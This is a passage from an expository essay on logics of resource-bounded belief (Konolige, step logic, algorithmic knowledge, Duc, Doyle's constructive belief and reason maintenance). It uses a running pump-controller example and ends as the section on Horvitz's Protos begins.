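The puzzle is still not easy, because a program must turn the question into 128 clauses before it can check it, and the level does not measure this work. Lakemeyer and Levesque count computation at a fixed level as tractable by assuming that the question and each stored sentence are short and that only the number of stored sentences grows. To predict how long a program will take, a designer therefore needs to know the form of the sentences and the method the program uses, as well as the level.

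The 2026 paper adds beliefs about one's own beliefs. People use these in ordinary reasoning, for example when they conclude that they have no older brother because they would know if they had one. A logically omniscient agent might have to search all the consequences of its beliefs to find that it does not know of a brother. Klassen suggests reading the premise more modestly, as "if I had an older brother, it would be obvious to me." In Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic, an agent at level k can correctly report what it believes and does not believe at that level and below, and the computation stays tractable under the same assumptions.

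If an agent does not believe a sentence at level k, it has no belief at that level about whether it would believe the sentence at level k + 1, because finding out would require the extra reasoning. This matters for an agent that has to decide how long to think, a choice that Klassen and colleagues leave to a separate mechanism. After one round of resolution on CASES, a program knows that it does not yet believe maintenance should be called. It has no belief about whether another round would change that, even though in this case it would.

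## Belief as what a limited procedure can derive

Kurt Konolige defined an agent's beliefs by the procedure that produces them. His *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with two chess programs about to play each other. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and the second says it does. Chess is a finite game, so the rules determine whether White can force a win, and the first program infers that the second knows the answer. The second agrees "upon reflection", and they decide there is no reason to play. But neither program could ever search the whole game. Their mistake is to assume that agents are logically omniscient.

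### Konolige's deduction model

Konolige's alternative, which he set out in a 1984 report (*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*) and a book of 1986, gives the agent a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules. The rules must be sound, meaning that they never lead from truths to a falsehood, but they may be incomplete. The agent believes exactly what the rules can derive:

the agent believes A if and only if A is derivable from the base set by the agent's own rules

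Suppose the only rule is modus ponens. In CHAIN, the agent applies it to OFF and "if OFF then UNCOOLED" to get UNCOOLED, and then to "if UNCOOLED then OPEN" to get OPEN, so it believes that the valve must be opened. In CASES, the agent has "if S1 then CALL" and "if S2 then CALL". To apply modus ponens to either, it needs S1 alone or S2 alone, but the base set contains only "S1 or S2", so it does not believe that it should call maintenance. It would believe this if the designer added a rule for reasoning by cases, which infers C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C".

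Reichgelt (1989) notes in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief* that the model can also represent other imperfect agents. The base set can leave out pump 3, so that an agent has no opinion about it. It can also contain both OFF and not-OFF without an agent with weak rules believing everything. The model is also easy to build. Konolige built it by leaving some of the rules out of a theorem prover.

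But an agent in this model already believes everything its rules can derive. If modus ponens is one of the rules, the agent believes the conclusion of a chain of a million implications as soon as it has the premises. The model therefore cannot represent an answer that the agent could derive with more time but has not derived yet. Reichgelt objects that if full logical closure is unacceptable because it ignores limited resources, closure under fewer rules is unacceptable for the same reason.

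Konolige's own chess programs are a difficult case for the model. A program that can find a mate in two moves has rules for generating moves and comparing the resulting positions. Applying those same rules enough times settles whether White can force a win. So under the model, the program either knows the answer already or lacks a rule that it uses in every game.

Konolige sketched a remedy, which was to attach to each sentence the number of rule applications needed to derive it. If A costs k and "if A then B" costs l, then B costs

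k + l + 1

Sentences in the base set have cost 0, so in CHAIN, UNCOOLED has cost 1 and OPEN has cost 2. An agent with a limit of 1 would believe that the tank is uncooled but not that the valve must be opened. Reichgelt found a flaw in Konolige's notation, which joined the cost label to the sentence with "and", as in "cost 2, and OPEN". An agent that can infer B from "A and B" can drop the label and keep OPEN, whatever its limit.

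Reichgelt repaired this by treating cost as a relation between a number and the name of a sentence, so that the agent cannot separate the two. He warned that the extra axioms might make the system too slow to use. The formula also counts shared work twice. If a program derives two facts from UNCOOLED and then combines them, the total includes the cost of UNCOOLED twice, although the program derived it only once.

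### Step logic

Jennifer Drapkin (later Elgot-Drapkin) and Donald Perlis, of the University of Maryland, made each inference take time. They complain in *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics* that other theories of limited reasoning let the agent draw fewer conclusions but still let it draw them instantly. In their step logic, the agent has a different set of beliefs at each time step. If it believes A at step i and "if A then B" at step j, it believes B at every step later than both.

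The simplest version, SL0, describes the agent from an observer's point of view. Drapkin and Perlis proved that the observer's theory can establish, for any sentence and any step, whether the agent has derived the sentence by that step. This avoids the limit that Church proved for reasoning with "all" and "some", because they ask only what the agent has derived so far.

The agent in SL0 starts with no information and picks up the axioms of logic gradually, the shorter ones first. It can prove only logical truths, so it never learns that pump 3 is off. For CHAIN, the premises have to come from outside. If they arrive at step 0, the run is:

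- Step 0: OFF; if OFF then UNCOOLED; if UNCOOLED then OPEN
- Step 1: UNCOOLED
- Step 2: OPEN

Suppose that the controller must set the valve at step 1, because the tank overheats after that. At step 1 it believes that the tank is uncooled but does not yet believe that the valve must be opened, so it leaves the valve shut. It reaches the second belief at step 2, when it is too late to act on it. Konolige's agent would have held both beliefs at step 0.

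An agent can also take the current time into account as it reasons. Drapkin and Perlis planned eight versions of step logic, SL0 to SL7, with different combinations of self-knowledge, a sense of time and the ability to retract beliefs. A later form called active logic has a clock rule that updates the agent's belief about the current time at every step. In an example from *An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning*, someone with a lunch appointment at noon works out at 11:30 that they should start walking at 11:45. At 11:44 they notice the time and put on their coat, and by the time it is on they conclude that they should leave.

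Reasoning about the time also takes time. Suppose the designer of the pump controller adds the rule, "if it is step 1, sound the alarm." The controller believes at step 1 that it is step 1, but it needs another step to apply the rule, so the alarm sounds at step 2. To make it sound at step 1, the designer has to write the rule for step 0. Drapkin and Perlis make the same point about a rescuer who wants to save a woman called Nell from an approaching train. The rescuer can fail to save her by spending too long on a plan, or on working out that the plan will take too long.

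Step logic assumes that every step takes the same time, which is doubtful when the agent has a large memory. The agent applies its rules wherever they fit, so with a thousand sentences in memory it may have to check nearly a million ordered pairs for a single round of modus ponens. It also draws every conclusion it can, useful or not. Doyle criticises deductive accounts of belief for leaving out the choice of which conclusions to draw.

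### Noticing a contradiction

Step logic gives the agent a chance to deal with a contradiction before it does much damage. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) treat correcting errors as part of ordinary reasoning. *On the reasoning of real-world agents* describes a rule in active logic by which an agent that has both P and not-P at one step records the contradiction at the next.

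The controller's log lists pump 3 as both off and running. At step 0 the controller has OFF, not-OFF and "if OFF then UNCOOLED". By step 1 it has derived UNCOOLED and recorded that OFF and not-OFF conflict. It can then stop relying on either entry until a new sensor reading supports one of them. It should also reconsider UNCOOLED, which depends on OFF.

In classical logic, the same log would imply every sentence Q. But even an agent that already has the logical truth "if not-OFF, then if OFF then Q" must use modus ponens twice to derive Q. The first use gives "if OFF then Q" at step 1, when the agent also records the conflict, so the warning comes in time to block the second use.

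The agent notices a contradiction only when the store contains both a sentence and its negation. If a thermometer reports that the tank is cooled, and the store contains OFF and "if OFF then UNCOOLED", the store is inconsistent from the start. But the agent doesn't derive UNCOOLED until step 1, so it records the conflict at step 2. A contradiction that takes a thousand steps to derive can stay in the store that long, and the agent may act on either of the conflicting claims in the meantime.

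Elapsed time can also be evidence about other agents. In a puzzle that Drapkin and Perlis use, a king has three white cards and two black ones. He throws two away unseen and puts one behind each of three wise men, who sit in a row. The man at the back sees the cards of the two men in front of him, the man in the middle sees only the front man's, and the front man sees none. After 29 minutes of silence, the front man announces that his card is white.

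He reasons that if the front and middle cards were both black, the man at the back would have known that his own was white and said so. The man in the middle can work this out too, so if he had seen a black card in front, he would have known that his own was white. He also said nothing, so the front card must be white. But the silence is evidence only if the others have had time to finish reasoning, and after two seconds they might still be thinking. Standard logics of knowledge cannot express this difference, so *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* models the puzzle with explicit steps.

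### Algorithmic knowledge

Programs do not always answer questions by applying inference rules. They may look up a table, search an index or run a truth-table test. In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a definition that covers all of these. Each agent has a local state, which consists of the data it has at the moment, and an algorithm that takes a sentence and the local state and answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". Then

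the agent explicitly knows A in state s if and only if its algorithm answers "yes" to A in s

An agent implicitly knows whatever is true in every world compatible with its local state, as in Hintikka's logic. An algorithm is sound if it answers "yes" only to what the agent implicitly knows and "no" only to what the agent does not. A sound algorithm may answer "don't know" to any or all questions.

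With the premises of both examples in the local state, the answers depend on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Must V be opened? (CHAIN) | Should maintenance be called? (CASES) |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the exact sentence in the store | don't know | don't know |
| Backward chaining, at most one rule | don't know | don't know |
| Backward chaining, no limit | yes | don't know |
| Truth table | yes | yes |

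This definition improves on the awareness set, which the designer had to write down sentence by sentence. Here the designer supplies a program that determines what the agent knows. The definition also covers failures of retrieval. For example, an algorithm that searches only the entries for the tank returns "don't know" if the answer is filed under the valve.

The definition alone supports very few predictions. An algorithm may answer "yes" to "A and B" and "don't know" to A, so we cannot infer what else an agent knows without examining its algorithm. The definition also puts no limit on how long the algorithm runs. The truth-table program in the last row would count as knowing a conclusion even if its table covered 138 basic statements and took longer than the age of the universe to compute. To represent a deadline, the designer has to build a time limit into the algorithm, as in the second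 row.

In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella recovers some general laws by requiring the algorithm to follow a deductive system. The agent explicitly knows what it can derive from its observations using the system's rules. This returns to Konolige's picture but adds implicit knowledge to the logic, so a formula can state that the agent in CASES implicitly knows CALL without explicitly knowing it. Pucella shows that for one agent, the decision problem for this logic is NP-complete, no harder than for ordinary propositional logic. That result concerns the difficulty of an observer's reasoning about the agent. The agent's own derivations may be easier or harder, depending on its rules.

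Kaplan and Schubert (2000) also leave the choice of procedure open, but require it to be a finite computation that meets certain constraints. Under those constraints, one agent can reason soundly about another's beliefs by simulating the other's procedure. For example, a supervising program could find out whether the pump controller believes OPEN by running the controller's procedure on a copy of its store, without needing a theory of which inferences are easy for controllers.

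### Duc's dilemma

Ho Ngoc Duc, a logician at Leipzig, thinks that taking rules away from agents is the wrong remedy for logical omniscience. Duc's *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* describes a dilemma between logical omniscience and logical ignorance. If a logic of belief keeps all the usual rules, its agents know everything that follows from their beliefs. If it drops enough rules to be realistic, its agents may be unable to make the simplest inference, and an observer can predict almost nothing about them. Duc thinks this is why designers keep returning to logics of omniscient agents, although they know that no such agents exist.

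Duc argues in a chapter of his thesis, *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, against the compromise of letting agents know only the obvious consequences of their beliefs, because there is no objective test of what is obvious. Proof length cannot serve as the test, since it depends on the proof system. The relative difficulty of CHAIN and CASES also depends on the logic, which supports his argument. CASES is harder than CHAIN in the logic of Liu and colleagues, and the two are equally hard in Lakemeyer and Levesque's. In a step logic with a rule for reasoning by cases, CHAIN takes two steps and CASES takes one.

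Duc proposes to limit how often the agent applies its rules, and to leave the rules themselves alone. An agent that knows the premises of a valid rule will know the conclusion "if she thinks hard enough". For modus ponens, the axiom is

if the agent knows A and knows "if A then B", then ⟨F⟩ the agent knows B

where ⟨F⟩ means "after some course of thought". Without ⟨F⟩, this would be one of the principles that make Hintikka's agents omniscient. With it, the agent need not know any particular consequence yet. Duc shows that it may even know "A and B" without knowing A.

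In CHAIN, the agent knows OFF and "if OFF then UNCOOLED", so after some thought it can know UNCOOLED. A further axiom ensures that it still knows "if UNCOOLED then OPEN", so after more thought it can know OPEN. In CASES, it can join the three premises into one sentence and then infer CALL. More generally, Duc proves that if A implies B in propositional logic, an agent that knows A can come to know B by thinking, provided that A and B are not about knowledge.

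The axiom against forgetting needs exceptions. "I do not know that the valve must be opened" may be true when the agent starts thinking and false when it finishes, so Duc restricts the axiom to sentences that thinking cannot make false. He also has to assume that the facts do not change while the agent thinks. That is reasonable in mathematics but less so in a pump room, where somebody may switch the pump on before the controller finishes reasoning about it.

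The proposal avoids omniscience, because the agent need not know any consequence now. Even if each chess program would know, with enough thought, whether White can force a win, the programs would still have good reason to play. The proposal also removes the restrictions on what an agent can in principle infer. But it doesn't specify how much thought is enough. "Some course of thought" could take a minute or a billion years, so an engineer cannot use the axiom to find out whether the controller will open the valve in time.

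Drapkin and Perlis give an example in which this gap causes trouble. Two agents must find out whether C is true. Each correctly concludes that the other could derive C after some thought, but then assumes that the other has already done so and makes no effort to derive it. As a result, neither agent derives C.

Duc addressed this problem in a later system, described in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, by adding time limits. Kˣ A means that the agent can reliably derive A within x units of time when asked. "Reliably" means that the agent can choose the right inferences, so a lucky guess is not enough. K⁰ A is explicit knowledge, and an agent knows A implicitly if Kˣ A holds for some x. If each step of CHAIN takes one unit, K² OPEN is true and K¹ OPEN is false, so the engineer can tell that deriving OPEN takes two units.

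The basic axioms still do not supply these numbers. They say that an agent that can derive A and "if A then B" can derive B in some finite time. For the time itself Duc turns to complexity theory. If the store has size m and the question has size l, he estimates that an agent testing truth assignments needs at most about

c × P(m) × 2^l

units, where c depends on the speed of the machine and P is a polynomial. This estimate is too low. It allows for every combination of values for the statements in the question, but the agent must also try the values of statements that occur only in the store. The question OPEN contains one basic statement, yet the truth table for CHAIN has eight rows, because OFF and UNCOOLED vary as well. The exponent should be the number of basic statements in the store and the question together. If Duc's formula were correct, a program could quickly test any store for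 consistency by asking whether it implies "OFF and not-OFF", and every problem in NP would have a fast method.

Even the corrected figure is only an upper limit. A chain of 138 statements has a truth table too long for Cherniak's imaginary computer, but a backward chainer can answer it almost instantly. To predict that an agent will not know something in time, we need a lower limit. Duc's example is encryption, where the sender wants to be sure that nobody without the key can work out the message soon enough to use it. Lower limits are much harder to establish, and nobody has proved them for the public-key ciphers in common use. The timed version therefore avoids the dilemma where good estimates exist, as they do for a controller with a fixed procedure and a small store. Where they don't, Duc's agents are still neither omniscient nor ignorant, but we cannot say when they will know what they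 are able to know.

### Working memory and background knowledge

Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini (2016), in *A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents*, put the agent's mental operations into the logic and divide its memory in two. Explicit beliefs are in working memory, where the agent can use them. Background knowledge is in long-term memory. Four operations change what is in working memory:

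- The agent perceives that A is true and adds A.
- It forgets A and removes it.
- If it explicitly believes A, and "if A then B" is part of its background knowledge, it infers B.
- If it explicitly believes A and explicitly believes B, it adds "A and B".

In their example, two robots look after a person who signals with a coloured light. Red means the person needs help, and green means the person is resting and does not want to be disturbed. Anne knows both signals, but Bob knows only the red one. When the light turns red, both robots believe that it is red, but they do not believe that the person needs help until they perform the inference from "red" to "help". When the light turns green, the corresponding inference leads Anne to believe that the person is resting, but it leaves Bob's beliefs unchanged. The logic can therefore distinguish a robot that has not yet drawn a conclusion from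 one that lacks the rule for drawing it.

CHAIN fits the same pattern if the two rules are background knowledge and a sensor reports that pump 3 is off. The controller perceives OFF, infers UNCOOLED and then infers OPEN. But it can also infer OPEN in one step. Balbiani and colleagues assume that background knowledge includes all its own logical consequences, so "if OFF then OPEN" is already in long-term memory. The same would be true of a chain of a hundred rules. In CASES, the rules for the two sensors together imply "if S1 or S2, then CALL", so an agent that perceives "S1 or S2" can infer CALL in one step. The number of inferences does not measure the work a real program would have to do, because the long-term memory is logically omniscient.

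Another problem is that the logic identifies an explicit belief with the set of worlds in which it is true, among those the agent considers possible. Background knowledge is true in all of those worlds, so every piece of it corresponds to the same set, and an agent that explicitly believes one piece must explicitly believe all of it. Suppose OFF is also in long-term memory, so that OPEN is part of the background knowledge too. If the controller perceives something trivial, such as "the pump is off or it is not", it immediately believes that the valve must be opened. The logic separates stored from usable information, but it cannot describe a program that retrieves one stored rule and misses another.

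## Doyle's proposal: choosing which conclusions to construct

In Konolige's model and in step logic, the contents of memory and the rules determine what the agent believes at any moment. In *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, Doyle (1989) argues that the agent also chooses which conclusions to construct.

Doyle divides an agent's beliefs into two kinds. Manifest beliefs are the entries in its memory. Constructive beliefs are the ones it builds from those entries when it needs them, and these are the beliefs it acts on. If M is the set of manifest beliefs and C the set of constructive beliefs, a logical theory says that

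C = f(M)

where f returns the logical consequences of M, or as many of them as a limited set of rules can reach. Doyle replaces this with

C ∈ F(M)

where F(M) contains every set of beliefs that it would be rational for the agent to construct from M. A set is rational if no alternative has a higher expected utility, given the agent's preferences about what to believe. Several sets may tie for first place, which is why F returns a collection and f returns only one set. An entry in memory is therefore just raw material, and the agent may leave it out of C altogether.

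Why should utility decide what an agent believes? Doyle's argument is that constructing beliefs is an activity. It takes time and effort, and it is the first half of every step of reasoning. The agent constructs C from its present memory and then uses C to decide what its memory should contain next. If δ is the second half and τ the whole step, then

τ = δ ∘ F

which means "apply F, then δ". Rational choice is the usual standard for judging activities, so Doyle applies it to F as well as to δ. A defender of logic could reply that F should draw the logical conclusions and leave all the choosing to δ. Doyle thinks this is impractical, partly because real programs often use the same procedures for both halves, and partly because F has choices of its own to make.

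### More than logic licenses, and less

One such choice arises when information is missing. Suppose that the controller has no report on pump 3. Sending someone to look costs 3 units. Assuming that the pump is running costs nothing if it is, but 20 units if it is off and the tank overheats. If the chance that it is off is 5 per cent, the expected cost of the assumption is

0.05 × 20 = 1

so the controller should assume that the pump is running. C then contains a belief that M does not imply. If the chance were 25 per cent, the expected cost would be 5 and the controller should send someone.

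Programs seldom do this calculation. Their designers make a rough judgement in advance and write a default rule, such as "assume that a pump is running unless it is reported to be off". A report that pump 3 is off defeats the assumption that it is running, and C no longer contains that assumption. Ordinary logic cannot describe this, because in ordinary logic a new premise never removes a conclusion.

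Doyle takes another example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who noticed that people pass directly from "today is Tuesday" to "tomorrow is Wednesday", a step he calls an immediate implication. This inference is not logically valid without a further premise about the order of the days. An agent that stored this premise as a statement could also reason backwards, from "tomorrow is not Wednesday" to "today is not Tuesday". An agent that has only a rule for the forward step can take that step without the premise, but it cannot reason backwards.

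C can also omit conclusions that the agent could easily reach. Suppose the controller has the premises of CASES, a rule for reasoning by cases and plenty of time, but it is two in the morning and no maintenance staff are on duty until six. The conclusion that it should call maintenance is useless until then, so the controller leaves CALL out of C, although M implies it, and constructs it at six. In Konolige's model the controller would believe CALL at both two and six, because its premises and rules have not changed. A limit on computing time would not explain the omission either, because the controller had time to spare.

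Doyle's main complaint about theories of limited resources is that they assume an agent should draw every conclusion its resources allow, as if more beliefs were always better. He also objects that they treat the limits as fixed, although an agent can sometimes postpone a deadline or reorganise its memory to find things faster.

Sometimes an agent would pay to remain ignorant. Doyle invents a cousin of Pascal called Rascal, who has made some shady deals and comes across the ten volumes of the tax code. In his country the penalty for overlooking a tax is a fine, but for knowingly evading one it is death. Rascal knows he would sometimes evade taxes he knew about, so he is better off not reading the code. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that ignoring information is irrational when it costs nothing to collect and use, and Doyle replies that the costs are often substantial. Rascal's reason is unusual,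 though, because if he could trust himself to pay any tax he found he owed, reading would save him the fine. A more ordinary case is a bureaucracy, or a computer system with autonomous parts, where recording a fact automatically starts an expensive investigation.

The remaining case is a memory that contradicts itself, like the log in which the night shift entered pump 3 as off and the day shift entered it as running. C has to contain less than such a log implies, since it implies everything. Logic can tell the controller to use a consistent part of the log, but not which part. Doyle's answer is to choose by expected utility. Suppose the controller thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the night shift was right. Opening the valve unnecessarily costs 2, and leaving it shut when the pump is off costs 20:

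- Relying on "off" has an expected cost of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.
- Relying on "running" has an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4.

The controller should rely on the entry that says the pump is off, even though that entry is probably wrong.

An ordinary decision-theoretic agent would also open the valve, but it would go on thinking that the pump was probably running. Doyle's agent saves effort by reasoning from a simpler set of beliefs, but a belief it chose for one purpose may be dangerous for another. If an electrician asks whether it is safe to touch the pump, the controller should say that the pump may be running. Doyle allows the agent to choose a different part of its memory for each action, and accepts that its actions may then look inconsistent. To reduce this inconsistency, he suggests that the agent keep its constructed beliefs from one action to the next where possible, but that would be a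 mistake when the electrician asks about the pump.

### Recording the reasons for beliefs

Doyle concedes that an agent cannot compare every set of beliefs it might construct, since there may be infinitely many, but the theory requires only that the agent's behaviour fit a rational choice. An agent can approximate such a choice by considering a few preferences at a time and putting a little effort into deciding how to use the rest. That decision also takes effort, as does deciding how to make it, but in practice well-chosen defaults end this regress after a level or two.

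Doyle's other approximations come from reason maintenance, a bookkeeping method he devised in the 1970s and explains in *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1994). The system labels each possible belief "in" or "out" and stores reasons of the form "A without B gives c". Such a reason supports c when every belief in A is labeled "in" and every belief in B is labeled "out". The default about pumps becomes "without OFF gives RUNNING". When a report changes OFF to "in", this reason stops applying, and RUNNING becomes "out" unless another reason supports it.

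The labels have to satisfy two principles. Stability requires a belief to be labelled "in" if and only if at least one of its reasons applies. Groundedness requires each belief labelled "in" to have a noncircular argument. Suppose "the tank is uncooled" and "the tank is hot" are each the only reason for the other. Labelling both "in" would be stable but not grounded.

CASES shows how one set of reasons can produce several sets of beliefs. A designer who wants the controller to assume that one sensor has failed, as long as it does not already believe the other has, could write:

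- without S2 gives S1
- without S1 gives S2
- S1 gives CALL
- S2 gives CALL

There are exactly two ways to label these beliefs. CALL is in under both, with either S1 in and S2 out or S2 in and S1 out. Either way, the controller concludes that it should call maintenance, without a rule for reasoning by cases. But it also believes, without evidence, that a particular sensor has failed. If it also has to order a replacement, it may order the wrong one.

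Reason maintenance is related to rational choice because a reason can express a preference about what to believe. *Reasoned Assumptions and Pareto Optimality* (Doyle 1985) describes default rules as preferences an agent has about its own mental state. On this reading, a grounded set of beliefs is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other set satisfies one of the reasons better without satisfying another less well. This is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Both labellings of CASES satisfy all four reasons, so the system has no basis for choosing between them, even if a new sensor 1 costs ten times as much as a new sensor 2. Doyle acknowledges that the method leaves out some of the agent's preferences.

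The recorded reasons also make it easier to update beliefs. In CHAIN, the system records that OPEN depends on UNCOOLED and that UNCOOLED depends on OFF. When someone restarts pump 3, the system can withdraw both conclusions and leave unrelated beliefs alone. Doyle hoped that such revisions would take less work than constructing every belief from scratch, but in 1989 he had no theoretical proof of this.

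### When a conclusion is worth storing

Doyle's original reason maintenance system kept all its conclusions in memory. A program could instead derive each one whenever it needed it, or store some and derive the others. In the 1992 survey, Doyle treats this as an economic decision. That a belief is true is no reason to store it, since a program could fill its whole memory with logical truths such as "the pump is off or it is not". It should store a belief if it expects to save more by not having to derive the belief again than it loses by keeping it. Doyle gives no formula, but the comparison amounts to

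n × (d − r) > s

where n is the number of times the agent expects to use the belief, d is the cost of deriving it, r is the cost of retrieving it and s is the cost of keeping it. Suppose the controller takes 2 seconds to derive OPEN and 0.1 seconds to look it up. If it expects to need OPEN ten times this month, storing it saves 19 seconds.

Keeping OPEN takes up space, and each extra entry may also slow every search of the memory. If this one adds a ten-thousandth of a second to a search, and the controller makes 100,000 searches a month, the searches take 10 seconds longer in total. The controller should store OPEN if it expects ten uses, but not if it expects five, which would save only 9.5 seconds. Doyle also takes into account the loss of space for other entries when memory is limited, and the work of refreshing entries where memory decays. A belief that is no longer useful may still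 be worth keeping if finding and deleting it would use more resources than leaving it there.

This explains why a well-designed program might not derive a simple conclusion, and why storing one belief can make others less available. But the designer has to predict which questions people will ask. A conclusion that the controller needs only once, in an emergency, fails the test if d measures only the seconds saved, but may pass if d includes the damage done by a late answer.

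### Limits that faster computers would not remove

More time or memory would change the answer to that calculation, but not the limits that Doyle (1989) describes in *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*. Decision theory allows an agent to have any complete and consistent set of beliefs and preferences. An agent's constitution forbids some of these sets because the agent or its designer has ruled them out.

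The fixed part of a constitution is a logic, possibly a very weak one, that sets a minimum standard of consistency and says which conclusions the agent must always draw. The changeable part consists of "laws of thought", which the agent can adopt or repeal. The reasons in a reason maintenance system are laws of this kind. "A without B gives c" allows the agent to be in state S only if

(A ⊆ S and B ∩ S = ∅) implies c ∈ S

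In words, if S contains everything in A and nothing in B, it must also contain c.

Suppose the controller has the law "OFF without CLEARED gives OPEN", where CLEARED means that an engineer has approved running the tank without cooling. Each of the three beliefs can be present or absent, so there are eight possible states. The law forbids only the state in which the controller believes OFF but neither CLEARED nor OPEN. The controller can't enter that state, however fast its processor is.

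Doyle compares such laws to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast while he listened to the Sirens. Ulysses knew that he would want to go to them, and that going would kill him. Similarly, a controller that reconsidered the valve every minute might notice each time that keeping it shut saves coolant, and overlook the slow damage to the tank. With the law, the controller doesn't have to work out the long-term consequences again, but it draws the conclusion even when it is useless. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle 1988) describes limited time as setting an upper bound on an agent's rationality in the short term, and its constitution as setting a lower bound, because the constitution provides some rationality without using any time or attention.

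Doyle also wants agents to be able to change their own laws when doing so serves their purposes. This weakens the comparison with Ulysses, who could not untie himself. If the controller can repeal the law whenever saving coolant looks attractive, the law offers little protection. The designer can put the law in the fixed part of the constitution, but then the controller cannot correct it if the designer was wrong.

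### Wishful thinking

Doyle distinguishes choosing beliefs by their expected utility from wishful thinking, in which an agent believes whatever it would like to be true. Wishful thinking ignores probability, whereas expected utility takes both probability and value into account. He thinks choosing beliefs by probability alone is equally mistaken, because all logical truths have the highest possible probability and most of them are worthless to the agent.

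In the 1992 survey, Doyle adds that wishful thinkers compare the wrong things. A student who thinks "I'll pass the test, because it would be terrible if I didn't" is comparing the value of passing with the value of failing, but should compare the consequences of believing they will pass with those of doubting it. A confident student may stop studying and fail, which is a reason not to believe they will pass.

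This resolves the student example, but under the theory an agent should still sometimes adopt beliefs it considers unlikely. Doyle accepts this and gives the example of a castaway in the Pacific with only a remote chance of rescue. People who despair die quickly, while those who firmly believe they will be rescued can survive for a long time, which makes rescue more likely. Doyle concludes that the castaway should believe each day that rescue will come that day.

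But a castaway who really believed this might also drink the last of the water. The calculation would have to include everything the castaway might do because of the belief, which is hard to foresee. The pump controller has the same problem if it relies on an improbable log entry to set the valve and then uses the same entry to advise the electrician. An agent could avoid this by keeping its probabilities separate from its assumptions and checking the probabilities before each important decision. These checks would use up some of the effort that the assumptions were supposed to save, and a castaway who kept checking the odds would presumably lose hope.

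An agent may have to construct its preferences in the same way as its beliefs, and this causes a further difficulty. Suppose M gives the agent no reason to prefer C to another set, C′, but C includes a preference for C′. If the agent chooses C, it will then consider that choice mistaken. Doyle therefore requires a choice to remain rational according to the preferences that result from it. He calls such a choice "ratified", a term he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In 1992 Doyle acknowledged that, because the choice refers to itself, nobody had yet given a fully satisfactory definition of rational constructive belief.

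Doyle also acknowledged that suitable preferences may make any set of beliefs rational. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to predict what a machine will believe, because an observer could explain any omission by saying that the program did not value the conclusion, much as an awareness set can leave out any sentence. The theory makes predictions only if somebody specifies the preferences beforehand, as with the costs in the valve example.

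### Combining default rules

The controller could add those costs because they were all in the same units. Default rules usually come without numbers, and they conflict. In a standard example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, Doyle and Wellman (1991) use a hungry donkey to show the problem with drawing no conclusion when defaults disagree. The donkey prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay, but the hay is nearby and the apples are farther away. If it refuses to choose because its preferences conflict, it will starve.

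Doyle and Wellman asked whether a general method could resolve all such conflicts. They treated each default rule, or each wider principle such as "prefer the more specific information", as a ranking of the possible states of belief. The method has to combine these rankings into one, much as an election combines voters' rankings of the candidates.

Majority voting is an obvious method, but it can fail with only three rules. Suppose the tank's thermometer shows a high temperature, and the controller could believe that the pump has stopped, that the valve has stuck or that the thermometer is broken. Its rules rank these explanations as follows:

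| Rule | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the most common fault | pump | valve | thermometer |
| Prefer the most specific information | valve | thermometer | pump |
| Prefer the most recent report | thermometer | pump | valve |

Two of the three rules rank the pump above the valve, two rank the valve above the thermometer, and two rank the thermometer above the pump. So whatever the controller believes, a majority of its rules rank another conclusion higher.

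In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Doyle and Wellman adapt his theorem to default reasoning. They ask for a method that satisfies five conditions:

- It accepts any set of rankings and combines them into one ranking without cycles.
- If at least one rule strictly prefers one state to another and no rule prefers the reverse, the combined ranking agrees.
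- The order of two states in the combined ranking depends only on how the rules rank those two.
- No single rule always determines the result.
- If any rule compares two states, the combined ranking compares them too, though it may declare a tie.

No method satisfies all five when there are more than two possible states of belief.

Declaring a tie whenever the rules disagree does not help. Suppose one rule ranks the pump first, then the valve, then the thermometer, and another ranks the thermometer first, then the pump, then the valve. The rules disagree about whether the thermometer ranks above or below the other two, so it ties with both. The pump and the valve should then tie with each other, but both rules prefer the pump.

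Arrow's theorem still applies even though default rules are a special kind of preference. Doyle and Wellman constructed six default rules that together rank three states in all six possible orders, so default rules can produce every conflict that Arrow's proof requires.

A designer can put the rules in a fixed order of priority, so that each one matters only when all the rules above it rank the options equally. Doyle and Wellman conclude that nobody should expect to do much better. But whenever the first rule ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too, which makes it a dictatorship as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* entry. If the first rule is "prefer the most common fault", the controller will diagnose a pump fault however many other rules point to the thermometer.

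The theorem applies to rankings, which order states from better to worse without measuring how much better one is than another. If the designer can estimate the loss from each possible mistake, in money or hours of production, the controller can weight those losses by their probabilities, as it did for the valve, and no cycle can arise. Doyle's proposal therefore works best where the designer can supply such numbers, even though default rules were meant to make them unnecessary.

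## Protos: a medical system that decides how long to compute

Doyle's proposal needs somebody to supply numbers for what a belief is worth. Eric Horvitz, a doctoral student at Stanford, did this between 1987 and 1990 for the choice between acting now and computing further, which any program with a deadline has to make. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990) describes Protos, a program that makes this choice for medical decisions.

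Protos uses belief networks, and computing exact probabilities in them can take longer than a patient can wait. In his 1987 paper, Horvitz complained that most research on limited resources had settled for simple satisficing rules, which might do far worse than a more careful analysis could. He preferred to keep decision theory and apply it to the computation itself.

### The value of a computation

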